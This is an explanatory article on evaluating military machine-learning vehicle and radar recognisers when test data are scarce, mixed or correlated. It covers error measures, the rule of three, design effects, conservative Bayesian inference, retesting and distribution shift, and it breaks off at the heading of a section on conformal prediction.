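# Testing military machine-learning systems when data are scarce and conditions change

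## What a test score assumes, and why military data break the assumption

Armed forces use machine-learning systems to pick out vehicles in drone video, match new images of a place to old ones, and flag objects in radar images for an analyst to check. Before a force uses such a system, someone has to decide whether it works well enough. The main evidence is usually a score, the share of test examples the system got right. Those examples come from the past and are often few, and they may not include the places, weather and opponents for which the force needs the system.

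Testers might accept a system if it makes no more errors than the people who now do the job. To apply this rule, they need error rates for both the system and the people, which come from test examples. The rule's usefulness therefore depends largely on what testers can conclude from a score.

The US Air Force asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, to study part of this problem. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the study committee knew of no major Air Force acquisition programme, except possibly classified ones, that had taken modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Each project devised its own tests because there were no common standards. The committee thought that the engineering principles behind aircraft testing still applied, but it listed several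 ways in which a learned system differs. Its behaviour is probabilistic and depends on the data behind it, retraining can change it after it enters service, and developers' tests are harder to separate from operational tests. The Department of Defense has since issued rules, including *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024.

### Learning from labelled examples

A typical vehicle recogniser is a supervised model, meaning that it learns from examples that people have labelled with the correct answer. Developers start with a function that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image's pixel values into a score for each possible label, such as "tank" or "truck". They feed in a labelled image, measure how far the scores are from the correct label, and change the parameters slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this over the whole training set, usually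 many times.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that a computer-vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning. An engineer can often read an ordinary program and predict its output for a given input. Nobody can do that by reading these parameters, so testers have to run the model and observe its output.

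Watching it on the training images would tell them little. A function with that many parameters can store the peculiarities of individual pictures and score almost perfectly on them without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. Developers therefore hold some examples back. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, used 959 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle in three parts. They had up to 360 images for training and used another 150 to monitor the training and choose the best version of the detector. The remaining 449 supplied the final score. The middle set has to be separate because a version that wins a contest on certain images will tend to look better on those images than it is. (Developers call it the "validation set", an unfortunate name, since validation has another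 meaning in official testing.)

Developers now find it harder to guarantee that a model was not trained on the test images, because they build on large general models whose training data they did not choose. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, applied one such model to vehicles cropped from public videos from Ukraine, and they note that its training data may have included those images. The same doubt applies to their other public images, but not to a set of unpublished recordings from a European defence project.

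Another safeguard is to keep test images from the supplier. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and adapted commercial image-recognition software to drone video, tested every model on data that the vendors had never seen. In 2019 and 2020, according to the National Academies, a new version of a model already in service scored worse than its predecessor. Users wanted the new version at once, and since all earlier updates had brought improvements, the team had to consider that the test was at fault. More test data gave the same result, so the team did not release the update. It then discovered that the vendor had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had delivered a poorly tested product. The episode is good evidence that data kept from the vendor can catch a bad version, but weaker evidence that a score predicts performance in the field. The team needed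 to know only which of two versions was better, and a test set can often show that even when its absolute scores would be wrong elsewhere.

### Four words for checking a system

Officials group this work under the acronym TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses evaluation as the broad term for judging whether, and how far, a system meets stated criteria. Testing is one way to get evidence for that judgement. It means measuring a defined characteristic by a fixed and repeatable procedure, such as counting how many images from a specified set a system labels correctly. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification. Validation means checking whether it serves its intended use, so the evaluator has to know who will use it and where.

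A system can pass verification by meeting its specification, yet fail validation because it doesn't meet its users' needs. For example, a recogniser that finds 95% of the tanks in a set of summer photographs, as its contract requires, can still be useless to a brigade that will fight in snow. The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, matches verification to developmental testing and validation to operational testing. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic conditions for use by typical military users.

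All of this assumes that a test has acceptance criteria, which are, strictly speaking, conditions set before the test begins. Project Maven had no formal requirements for a model's performance. The National Academies report that acceptance rested mainly on an agreement between the team and the users that a model had done adequately under operational conditions.

### What the error measures count

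A system that looks for one kind of target among other vehicles can raise an alarm at something that is not a target (a false positive) or miss a target (a false negative). The first error may put a farmer's lorry on a target list, and the second may leave a rocket launcher uncounted.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it doesn't distinguish missed targets from false alarms. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that set off an alarm. Project Maven used precision, recall and F-scores, which combine precision and recall into one number.

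When targets are rare, these measures can give very different impressions of the same system. Take 10,000 vehicles of which 1% are targets, and a system with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All vehicles | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are right, a precision of 32%. The system errs on only one non-target in fifty, but there are so many non-targets that about two alarms in three point at the wrong vehicle. The system's accuracy of 98% does not reflect this problem, and a device that never raised an alarm would reach 99%.

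If p is the share of targets among the vehicles, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then precision equals pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). On a test set where half the vehicles are targets, the same system would have a precision of 98%. For nine in ten alarms to be correct when only 1% of vehicles are targets, its developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

People who assemble test sets look for military vehicles, so targets tend to make up a far larger share of a test set than of the traffic on a road behind the front. Every image in the collection that Fokkinga and colleagues used belongs to one of 15 military classes, which suits their purpose but gives little evidence about how often a detector would mistake a civilian vehicle for a howitzer. Precision measured on one mix of vehicles does not hold for another, even when recall and the false-positive rate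 stay the same.

### The assumption behind the score

The usual interpretation of a test score assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID). "Independent" means that, once the overall error rate is known, the result on one image gives no further information about the result on another. "Identically distributed" means that the test images and those the system will process later come from the same source in the same proportions.

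A factory that tests 500 light bulbs picked at random from a day's output comes close to meeting this assumption for the rest of that day's bulbs. Where the assumption holds, the error rate on held-back examples is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. The estimate will be off by some amount in any one test, but it does not tend to be too high or too low, and it is likely to be closer when there are more examples. Statisticians express the remaining doubt as a confidence interval, a range around the measured score.

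Testers cannot draw a random sample of images from a war that has not begun. According to the National Academies committee, data must be sound, meaning that each example is a legitimate instance of what the system might receive, and complete, meaning that the examples together cover everything it might receive. The committee judged completeness clearly harder to achieve, and warned that a model is unlikely to perform as expected in the field without it. The Department of Defense adds that gaps matter so much with learned systems because small changes in input can change the output, so a tester cannot safely assume that conditions close to the tested ones will give similar results.

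Military data are scarce, heterogeneous and non-IID. These problems often occur together, but each makes a test score less reliable in a different way.

### Scarce data

An army can photograph its own tanks whenever it likes, but it has far fewer chances to photograph an opponent's, especially the newest models. Secrecy often keeps pictures taken during operations from the people who build and test recognisers. Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO write that access to operational imagery is often restricted, and that collecting images across all the relevant viewpoints, distances and surroundings is costly or infeasible. Their 959 photographs came from the public web.

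Labelling is the other bottleneck, and it is worst for the images that are hardest to read. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from radar echoes, in which a layman cannot tell one vehicle from another. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 survey, attributes the shortage of labelled examples to the cost and expertise that labelling requires. It adds that existing datasets cover few types of target, with uneven numbers of examples for each. Developers can try to supplement a small dataset with data from elsewhere, but *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (2026) cites military targets as a case where such data are also scarce.

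A shortage of data weakens the test as well as the training. Fokkinga and colleagues had between 21 and 50 test images per class. In a class with 21, a single missed vehicle lowers recall by almost five percentage points. Synthetic images helped with training, raising the detection score by up to eight points when the researchers had only eight real photographs per class, but they still tested every detector on the same 449 real photographs. Alblas and colleagues had only 289 images from Ukraine, so they used all of them both to set up their method for finding systematic errors and to try it out. With a comparison set of 8,040 dog photographs, they could use separate images for each step. MITRE's *Future State of Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a briefing from a non-profit research organisation that supports the Pentagon, had already described the short supply of training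 data as a critical gap that limits robust evaluation.

The Defense Science Board is more optimistic about systems that recognise major combat equipment. It holds that training data for these systems are available across different environments, with and without objects that could cause confusion, and that existing test processes are generally adequate. This need not contradict the Dutch researchers, because a large power with decades of its own recordings is in a different position from an institute that gathers pictures from the web. The Board's reasoning also depends on equipment and sensors changing slowly. This suggests that scarcity depends on the particular owner and target, so a tester should establish it case by case.

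### Heterogeneous data

When data are scarce, people combine whatever they can find, so the resulting dataset mixes different recording conditions. For example, the unpublished recordings that Alblas and colleagues used consist of 1,813 vehicle images from 80 videos, shot at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. Some cameras were on drones, and others were on the ground or on moving vehicles. One part shows Nordic snow and the other a milder climate with some rain, and trees hide some of the vehicles.

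Training and test images can differ because of viewing angle alone. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the training images come from a radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal. The test images show the same types of vehicle, but they are taken at 15 degrees in the easy test and at angles as steep as 45 degrees in the harder ones.

Labels differ too, which is easier to overlook because the difference doesn't show in the images. Alblas and colleagues had one set labelled by model, such as T-72 or Leopard 2, and another labelled by function, such as "self-propelled artillery". The two can't be pooled without losing the finer distinctions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single class, "vehicle", in order to test models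 with civilian training on a military task. This made the comparison possible, but a model could get a perfect score on the vehicle class while being unable to tell a bus from a tank.

A test set can include varied conditions and still satisfy the IID assumption. For example, if a system will spend a third of its life over snow, a third of the test images can be drawn at random from snow scenes. But the proportions in a pooled test set reflect which data happened to be available. The average score over the pool then describes a mixture of conditions that no unit will meet, and a tester can raise or lower the score by adding easy or hard images.

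### Dependent data and adapting opponents

Military images tend to come in bursts. A drone circling a vehicle can record hundreds of frames in which the light, the background and the vehicle hardly change. If the system gets one of these frames wrong, it will probably get its neighbours wrong too. The 289 vehicle images from Ukraine came from only three videos. Alblas and colleagues report an accuracy of 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, and connect the differences with video quality. As evidence about a fourth video, the set is therefore closer to three observations than to 289. If they had found only the first and third videos, they would have measured an accuracy above 80% and would not have known that it could fall to 45% on another video.

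Bursts also make held-back examples a less reliable test. If a developer splits the frames at random, frames from the same few seconds end up in both the training and test sets, so the model is tested on near-copies of pictures it was trained on. Developers can avoid this by holding back whole flights, but a small collection then leaves very few flights for testing.

Opponents break the other half of the assumption, that the source stays the same. They cover real vehicles with nets, place dummies in open fields, and change their habits once they learn what the other side can see. In the Defense Science Board's example of a rapidly adapting adversary, developers of systems to suppress roadside bombs could have days or only hours to produce a new capability, and testers had to keep up. The Board also describes tampering with what a sensor receives as a modern version of camouflage. A military's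 own changes matter too, since a new sensor can alter the quality of the images that reach the model.

Any such difference between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use is a distribution shift. Fog exposes a recogniser's weaknesses only by chance, but an enemy who can observe the system's failures will look for the conditions that produce them and deliberately create more of those conditions. Past error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the system will fail against such an enemy. The National Academies committee notes that the usual response to changed conditions is to retrain the model on new observations, which produces a new version that needs its own evaluation.

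### An example recogniser

To illustrate these difficulties, suppose an army is considering a vehicle classifier for its drones. It has 600 test images from ten flights of 60 images each, nine in clear weather and one over snow. The classifier makes 11 errors on the 540 clear-weather images and 18 on the 60 taken over snow, for an overall error rate of 4.8%.

The images are few, mix two kinds of conditions, and arrived in bursts of 60. The proportion of snow images reflects the flying schedule, not a forecast of where the army will fight. All the snow images come from a single flight, so nobody can tell from the test set whether the errors were caused by snow or by something else about that flight, such as haze or a badly focused camera.

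## Statistical theory: how much a small, dependent sample can prove

The example recogniser got 29 of its 600 test images wrong, an error rate of 4.8%. The more independent evidence those images contain, the closer its error rate in service is likely to be to that figure. Testers can calculate how close, given some assumptions. The calculation is simplest for a test with no errors, which is also the best result a supplier can hope for.

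### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can't conclude that p is zero, because a system that fails occasionally will often survive a short test. They can only rule out values of p so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely. By convention "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the highest failure rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

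(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3, so a test for one in 1,000 that produces two failures needs about 6,300 trials.

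The trials must also involve the kind of object that the claim is about. If an army wants to show that a recogniser mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 for a military lorry, it needs 3,000 independent images of ambulances. Images of tanks don't count towards this total. Military collections are far smaller. The smallest class in the Dutch set of vehicle photographs had 21 test images, and even a perfect score on 21 images leaves an error rate of 13% possible.

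### Images that come in clusters

Images from the same flight are not independent, and the effect on a test score follows from how variances add up. Count each image as 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let σ² be the variance of that result. The average of m independent results has a variance of σ²/m. If any two results from the same flight have a correlation of r, every pair adds a further term to the variance, and the variance of the average becomes

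(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would contain as much information. For the example recogniser, with ten flights of 60 images, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation within a flight (r) | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the error rate |
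|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 600 | 3.4% to 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 3.95 | 152 | 2.4% to 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 47 | 1.4% to 15% |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 20 | 0.8% to 24% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. Suppose the army will approve the recogniser only if the upper end of the interval is below 8%. It would approve the recogniser if it treated the images as independent, but not if it assumed a correlation of 0.2.

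The army has no good way to find out which correlation is right, because ten flights are too few for a reliable estimate. If the 11 clear-weather errors were spread evenly over the nine clear flights, the recogniser's results would imply a correlation of about 0.15, but nearly all of that comes from the one flight over snow. A careful tester would therefore report the interval for several values of r.

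Longer recordings hardly help, because as the number of images per flight grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of flights divided by r. With r = 0.2, ten flights can never be worth more than 50 independent images. If the same 600 images came from 100 flights, six from each, the design effect would be 2 and the effective sample size would be 300. The rule of three also depends on the effective sample size. With a design effect of 12.8, 3,000 images with no errors are worth about 234 independent images and support an upper bound of 1.3% on the error rate, not 0.1%.

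The estimate for snow is even less certain. A tester who treated the 60 snow images as independent would report an error rate of 30%, with an interval of 20% to 43%, but that interval applies only to images from the same flight. An interval for snow in general depends on how much error rates vary between snow flights, which can't be estimated from a single flight. If the tester uses a value of r = 0.2 from elsewhere, the 60 images are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, and the interval widens to about 7% to 71%.

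In a guide for people who evaluate models for the US Department of Defense, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) explains that more samples reduce the random variation in a score, while more diverse samples reduce its bias, meaning its tendency to be wrong in one direction. The laboratory gives no minimum number of samples, but calls for a test set large enough that scores would not vary much between sets drawn the same way. It also suggests scoring subsets separately to see how a model does under particular conditions.

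The same guide has a chapter on "sample uncertainty", by which it means small changes to individual inputs, such as blur, noise or a slight rotation, and not the sampling error discussed above. Evaluators should plot performance against the size of the change, both for random changes and for the changes most damaging to that particular model. The guide recommends favoring a model whose performance declines slowly, even if it scores slightly worse on the unaltered images. Where possible, evaluators should vary the scene itself as well as the recorded image.

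Testing on altered copies of images is an easy way to find weaknesses when test images are scarce, but it doesn't make the test set larger in the statistical sense. Ten altered copies of every image would give the example recogniser 6,000 pictures, all still from the same ten flights.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met the limits of testing long before machine learning, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center in 1993, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would still expect to wait 114 years for the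 first failure, and one failure would be far too few for a confident estimate.

Testers might get around this by extrapolating. They repair each fault they find, note how much longer the program then runs before failing, and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

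Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a similar pattern at much lower levels of reliability. In test data from a command-and-control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

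They also calculated that if a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the tester has no other information about it, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, unless there were strong reasons to trust the program before the test began. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but the standard also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

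The best-known modern version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were as safe as human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated 275 million miles without a death, which follows from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). No developer had then driven more than about 1.3 million miles, and Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. Ten million miles without a death would still be consistent with a death rate about 27 times the human one.

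*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, to estimate the billions of miles needed to show an improvement on human drivers. The 275-million-mile figure comes from a binomial calculation, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* notes, so the objection does not apply to it.

How hard it is to prove a failure rate depends on how low the rate is and how many independent trials are available. Few armies would demand a rate of one in a billion from a vehicle recogniser, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than comparable civil ones, because armed forces trade safety against protection from the enemy. But an army with ten flights of test images has too few independent trials to prove even a rate of one in 1,000, just as an aircraft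 maker has too few to prove one in a billion.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to use that knowledge. An assessor states how probable different failure rates seem before the test (the prior), then revises those probabilities using the results. But few people can justify a complete set of prior probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior.

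Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineers' goal." Many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so no prior consistent with the statement could justify less confidence.

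For a test without failures the worst case is simple. Let g be the engineers' goal, b the limit that the system must meet (which is less strict than the goal), and θ the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets the goal. The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ at exactly g, the highest failure rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the system is within the limit is at least

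θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The prior sets the weights θ and 1 − θ, which multiply the probabilities of a clean run at the goal failure rate and at the limit, respectively. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials and the goal is one in 10,000. If θ is 90%, an assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 830 clean trials, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If θ is 10%, the same confidence takes about 5,700. For the self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues report 69 million miles with strong prior confidence and 476 million with weak, compared with RAND's 275 million.

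The shorter test is dangerous if the 90% was unjustified. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials, exactly at the limit, has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without failure but a 44% chance of completing 830. An assessor who should have started at 50% could justify only 68% confidence after those 830 trials, not 95%. The method guards against unjustified assumptions about everything except θ and the goal. It also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the test runs.

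The value of the method therefore depends on where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, experience with similar systems, and formal checks on a simple backup that can stop the car if the learned part fails. Many recognisers have no such backup. As for experience, Littlewood and Strigini show that if n earlier products of the same process all succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, an army would need eight earlier recognisers, all known to have met the goal of one failure in 10,000. By the rule of three, proving this for each one would have taken about 30,000 trials without a failure. The US Air Force had no such record in 2023, when hardly any of its learned systems were beyond the prototype stage.

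Conservative Bayesian inference is thus most useful to a force that has good evidence besides test results and wants to know how much testing that evidence can replace. It helps little with the example recogniser's overall error rate, because 29 failures already give a fair estimate and the uncertainty comes from having only ten flights. It is better suited to rare and serious errors, such as mistaking an ambulance for a rocket launcher.

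### When the trials are not independent

The formula above still assumes independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the idea to classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions and examines what happens when the assessor merely has some doubt about independence.

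In their example, confidence at first rises with every failure-free trial, but it later falls and eventually approaches zero. This happens because a very long failure-free run could mean either that the system is good or that conditions stayed easy throughout. If an assessor gives the second explanation even a small prior probability, a long enough run makes it the more likely one. A drone that films the same dry road for a month produces this kind of record. The model uses the worst case at every step, so a real assessor need not lose all confidence, but the result shows that extra trials under unchanged conditions can stop adding evidence.

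Salako and Muhammad also found that an assessor's confidence depends on how detailed the test records are. Suppose a classifier has passed a long test and then makes one mistake. An assessor who knows only that it made "an error" can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes, but one who knows that the error was a missed target may never regain it. Without evidence that even good classifiers miss some targets, the assessor's prior allows for the possibility that a good one practically never does, so a single miss counts heavily against the system. With such evidence, confidence can recover, but in the most extreme case Salako and Muhammad plotted, recovery took about 1,000 times as many trials as the less detailed record suggested.

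Less information thus led to a more favourable result, even though both calculations were meant to be conservative. When records don't distinguish false alarms from misses, they propose calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two and using the lowest. Testers can avoid this with very little effort by recording the type of each error.

### Using the same test set again

All these calculations assume one system and one test. In practice, a supplier whose system fails will revise it and try again. Suppose 20 successive versions each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so that each has a 5% chance of completing a test of 3,000 trials without a failure. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The evaluator would approve that version even though it is no better than the others.

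Versions of the same model usually share many of their errors, which lowers this figure. But a developer who learns which images caused the failures can adjust the next version to fit those images, which raises it.

An evaluator can allow for repeated attempts in advance. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 attempts, each attempt can carry only a 0.25% risk, which takes about 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. Allowing 20 attempts therefore only doubles the test set. The calculation holds only if the developer learns nothing from each attempt except that the version failed, because any further feedback lets information about the test images into the next version.

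MIT Lincoln Laboratory's guide likewise advises against using test data again in later tests once developers have received it, because it is no longer unseen. Ideally, the evaluator provides a completely new set at each milestone. Otherwise, the evaluator can send the images without labels and score the developer's answers, or get the model from the developer and run it privately. The guide also recommends asking developers to predict their score, since a large gap between the predicted and actual scores suggests that the model has fitted its training data too closely.

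An army with ten flights can't collect a new test set for every version, so its most practical option is to run the model privately, which keeps the images usable for testing later versions.

### Evidence from before a retraining

Retraining also weakens the evidence, because the earlier results describe a model that is no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a repair to ordinary software may introduce a new fault, with no limit to the damage it could do, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be running the program for a long time without seeing a failure from it. Retraining can be a larger change than a repair to a few lines of code, since it can alter every parameter in a model.

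Developers will usually argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one. If an assessor could be certain of that, all the earlier test results would carry over. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing is needed when the assessor is less than certain. In their example, the old version of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million miles it needs. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it has to drive about 19 million more. At 80%, it has to drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The new version can need more miles because the assessor had strong prior confidence that the old one met the engineers' goal, whereas the new one is supported only by the belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. In Project Maven, an update scored below the model it was meant to replace, which is a reason not to set confidence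 that a new version is no worse too high.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, sought a compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. They let the assessor hold a separate prior belief about the system's reliability after the change. In their example, with 90% confidence that things have not become worse, 1,000 old driving scenarios without a failure replace about 120 new ones. Adding more old scenarios eventually brings hardly any further gain. They name retraining as one of the changes that raise this problem, but their example moves the same car from winter to summer, and they leave changes to the system itself for later work.

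## Statistical theory: what can be inferred when conditions change

Test results from before a change of season, region or opponent can still be useful, but how useful depends on what has changed. An assessor can express their remaining usefulness as a degree of belief, as in the example of the car that moves from winter to summer, or estimate it from data using statistical methods. Each statistical method works for some kinds of change and fails for others, so a tester first has to consider which kind to expect.

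### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. An army faces this kind of shift if it tests its recogniser over summer fields and then uses it over snow, because the images change but a T-72 should still be labelled a T-72. If x is the image and y is the correct label, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.

In a label shift, the mix of classes changes, but the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose an opponent prepares an offensive and rocket launchers rise from 1% to 10% of the vehicles near the front. The system whose precision was 32% at the 1% rate keeps its recall and false-positive rate, but its precision rises to 84%. Testers can calculate the new precision without new images if they know the new mix.

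In a concept shift, the correct label for a given image changes, so P(y | x) changes. Suppose the label is "hostile vehicle" and an army starts using tanks captured from its opponent. An image that would once have shown a hostile tank may now show a friendly one. A recogniser that reports only the type of tank would not have this problem, so developers can avoid some concept shifts by choosing labels that describe what is visible and using other sources to establish who owns the vehicle.

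### Reweighting old results

If only the inputs have changed, testers can correct an old score by counting some test images more heavily than others. This is called importance weighting. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common such images were in the test and q(x) is how common they will be in use.

Suppose the army expects half of its flights to be over snow. Snow images made up a tenth of the test, so each one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each clear-weather image gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The example recogniser had an error rate of 2.0% in clear weather and 30% over snow, so its estimated overall error rate is 16% with weighting, compared with 4.8% without weighting.

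The corrected estimate is less certain than the original because half of it now rests on 60 images. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. The weights add up to 600 and their squares to about 1,667, which gives an effective sample size of 216 images. The formula assumes that results vary equally in both conditions, so it is only a guide. It also treats the images as independent, so the last column of the table divides the effective sample size by the design effect of 12.8, which applies if results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.2.

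| Share of use over snow | Estimated error rate | Effective sample size, independent images | Effective sample size, correlated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as tested) | 4.8% | 600 | 47 |
| 25% | 9.0% | 480 | 38 |
| 50% | 16% | 216 | 17 |
| 90% | 27% | 74 | 6 |

The army wanted the upper end of its interval to be below 8%. If snow accounts for more than about 21% of use, the estimate is above 8% even before allowing for uncertainty. The decision therefore depends heavily on a forecast of where the army will fight, and that forecast cannot come from testing the recogniser.

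Weighting can't make up for conditions that nobody tested. If all ten flights had taken place in clear weather, p(x) would be zero for snow images, and their weight would require dividing by zero. The army would have to fly over snow or leave snow out of the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions for which it approves the system. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue similarly that the conditions in which developers measured a self-driving car's performance are part of any claim about that performance. Extending the claim to other conditions takes more evidence.

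The method also goes wrong when the shift is of another kind. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used old labelled data to estimate the current F-score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. When customers had actually become less active, the weighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, while assuming no change would have been off by 0.12. In another trial, a simulated fault recorded zero activity for half of the customers, whatever they had done. The weighted estimate was then off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 error from assuming no change.

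A military counterpart would be a thermal camera that has lost sensitivity. Its images of running vehicles look like older images of cold ones, so weighting would give more influence to test images of vehicles that really were cold. A tester who sees only that the images are darker than before can't tell whether the vehicles or the camera changed, and has to check the camera separately.

### A limit on the error in new conditions

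Importance weighting produces an estimate. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that the error in new conditions also has an upper limit. For a classifier h, old conditions S and new conditions T,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the unknown error rate in the new conditions, and ε_S(h) is the error rate that an ordinary test measures in the old ones.

The term ½d(S, T) measures how far apart the two sets of conditions are for this type of classifier. It is the largest difference that any pair of these classifiers can show between their rate of disagreement with each other in S and in T. If two recognisers disagree on 5% of clear-weather images and on 40% of snow images, the term is at least 35 percentage points.

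Finally, λ is the lowest sum of error rates in S and T that any single classifier of the type could achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well in both conditions, so training on old data can't be expected to produce one that works in the new conditions.

Testers can estimate d from finite samples of the old and new conditions, as *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) notes. The samples need no labels, because testers can measure how often two classifiers disagree without knowing the correct answers. The calculation can still be hard, according to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), because it requires searching for the most extreme pair of classifiers. But λ depends on the correct answers in the new conditions, so testers cannot estimate it without labels from those conditions. Researchers often assume that λ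 is small. *UDALM* (2021), a paper on adapting language models to new subjects, describes ignoring it as normal practice, while *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) cautions against doing so.

Suppose, as in the captured-tank example, that 10% of the vehicles in view have changed sides but look exactly as before. The images are the same, so d is zero, and a tester who compared only the images would find no difference. But any classifier will be wrong about those vehicles either before or after the change, so λ is at least 10%.

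The limit is also too loose to serve as an acceptance figure for modern recognisers. Large neural networks are so flexible that some pair of them would agree on every clear-weather image and disagree on every snow image. ½d is then 100%, so the formula allows any error rate. If the army has a good set of labelled images from the new conditions, it can measure ε_T(h) directly and does not need the formula. The result is more useful for examining a supplier's argument. A supplier who shows that a recogniser worked in the old conditions, and that the new images look to it like the old ones, has addressed ε_S(h) and d but has given no evidence about λ.

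### Conformal prediction

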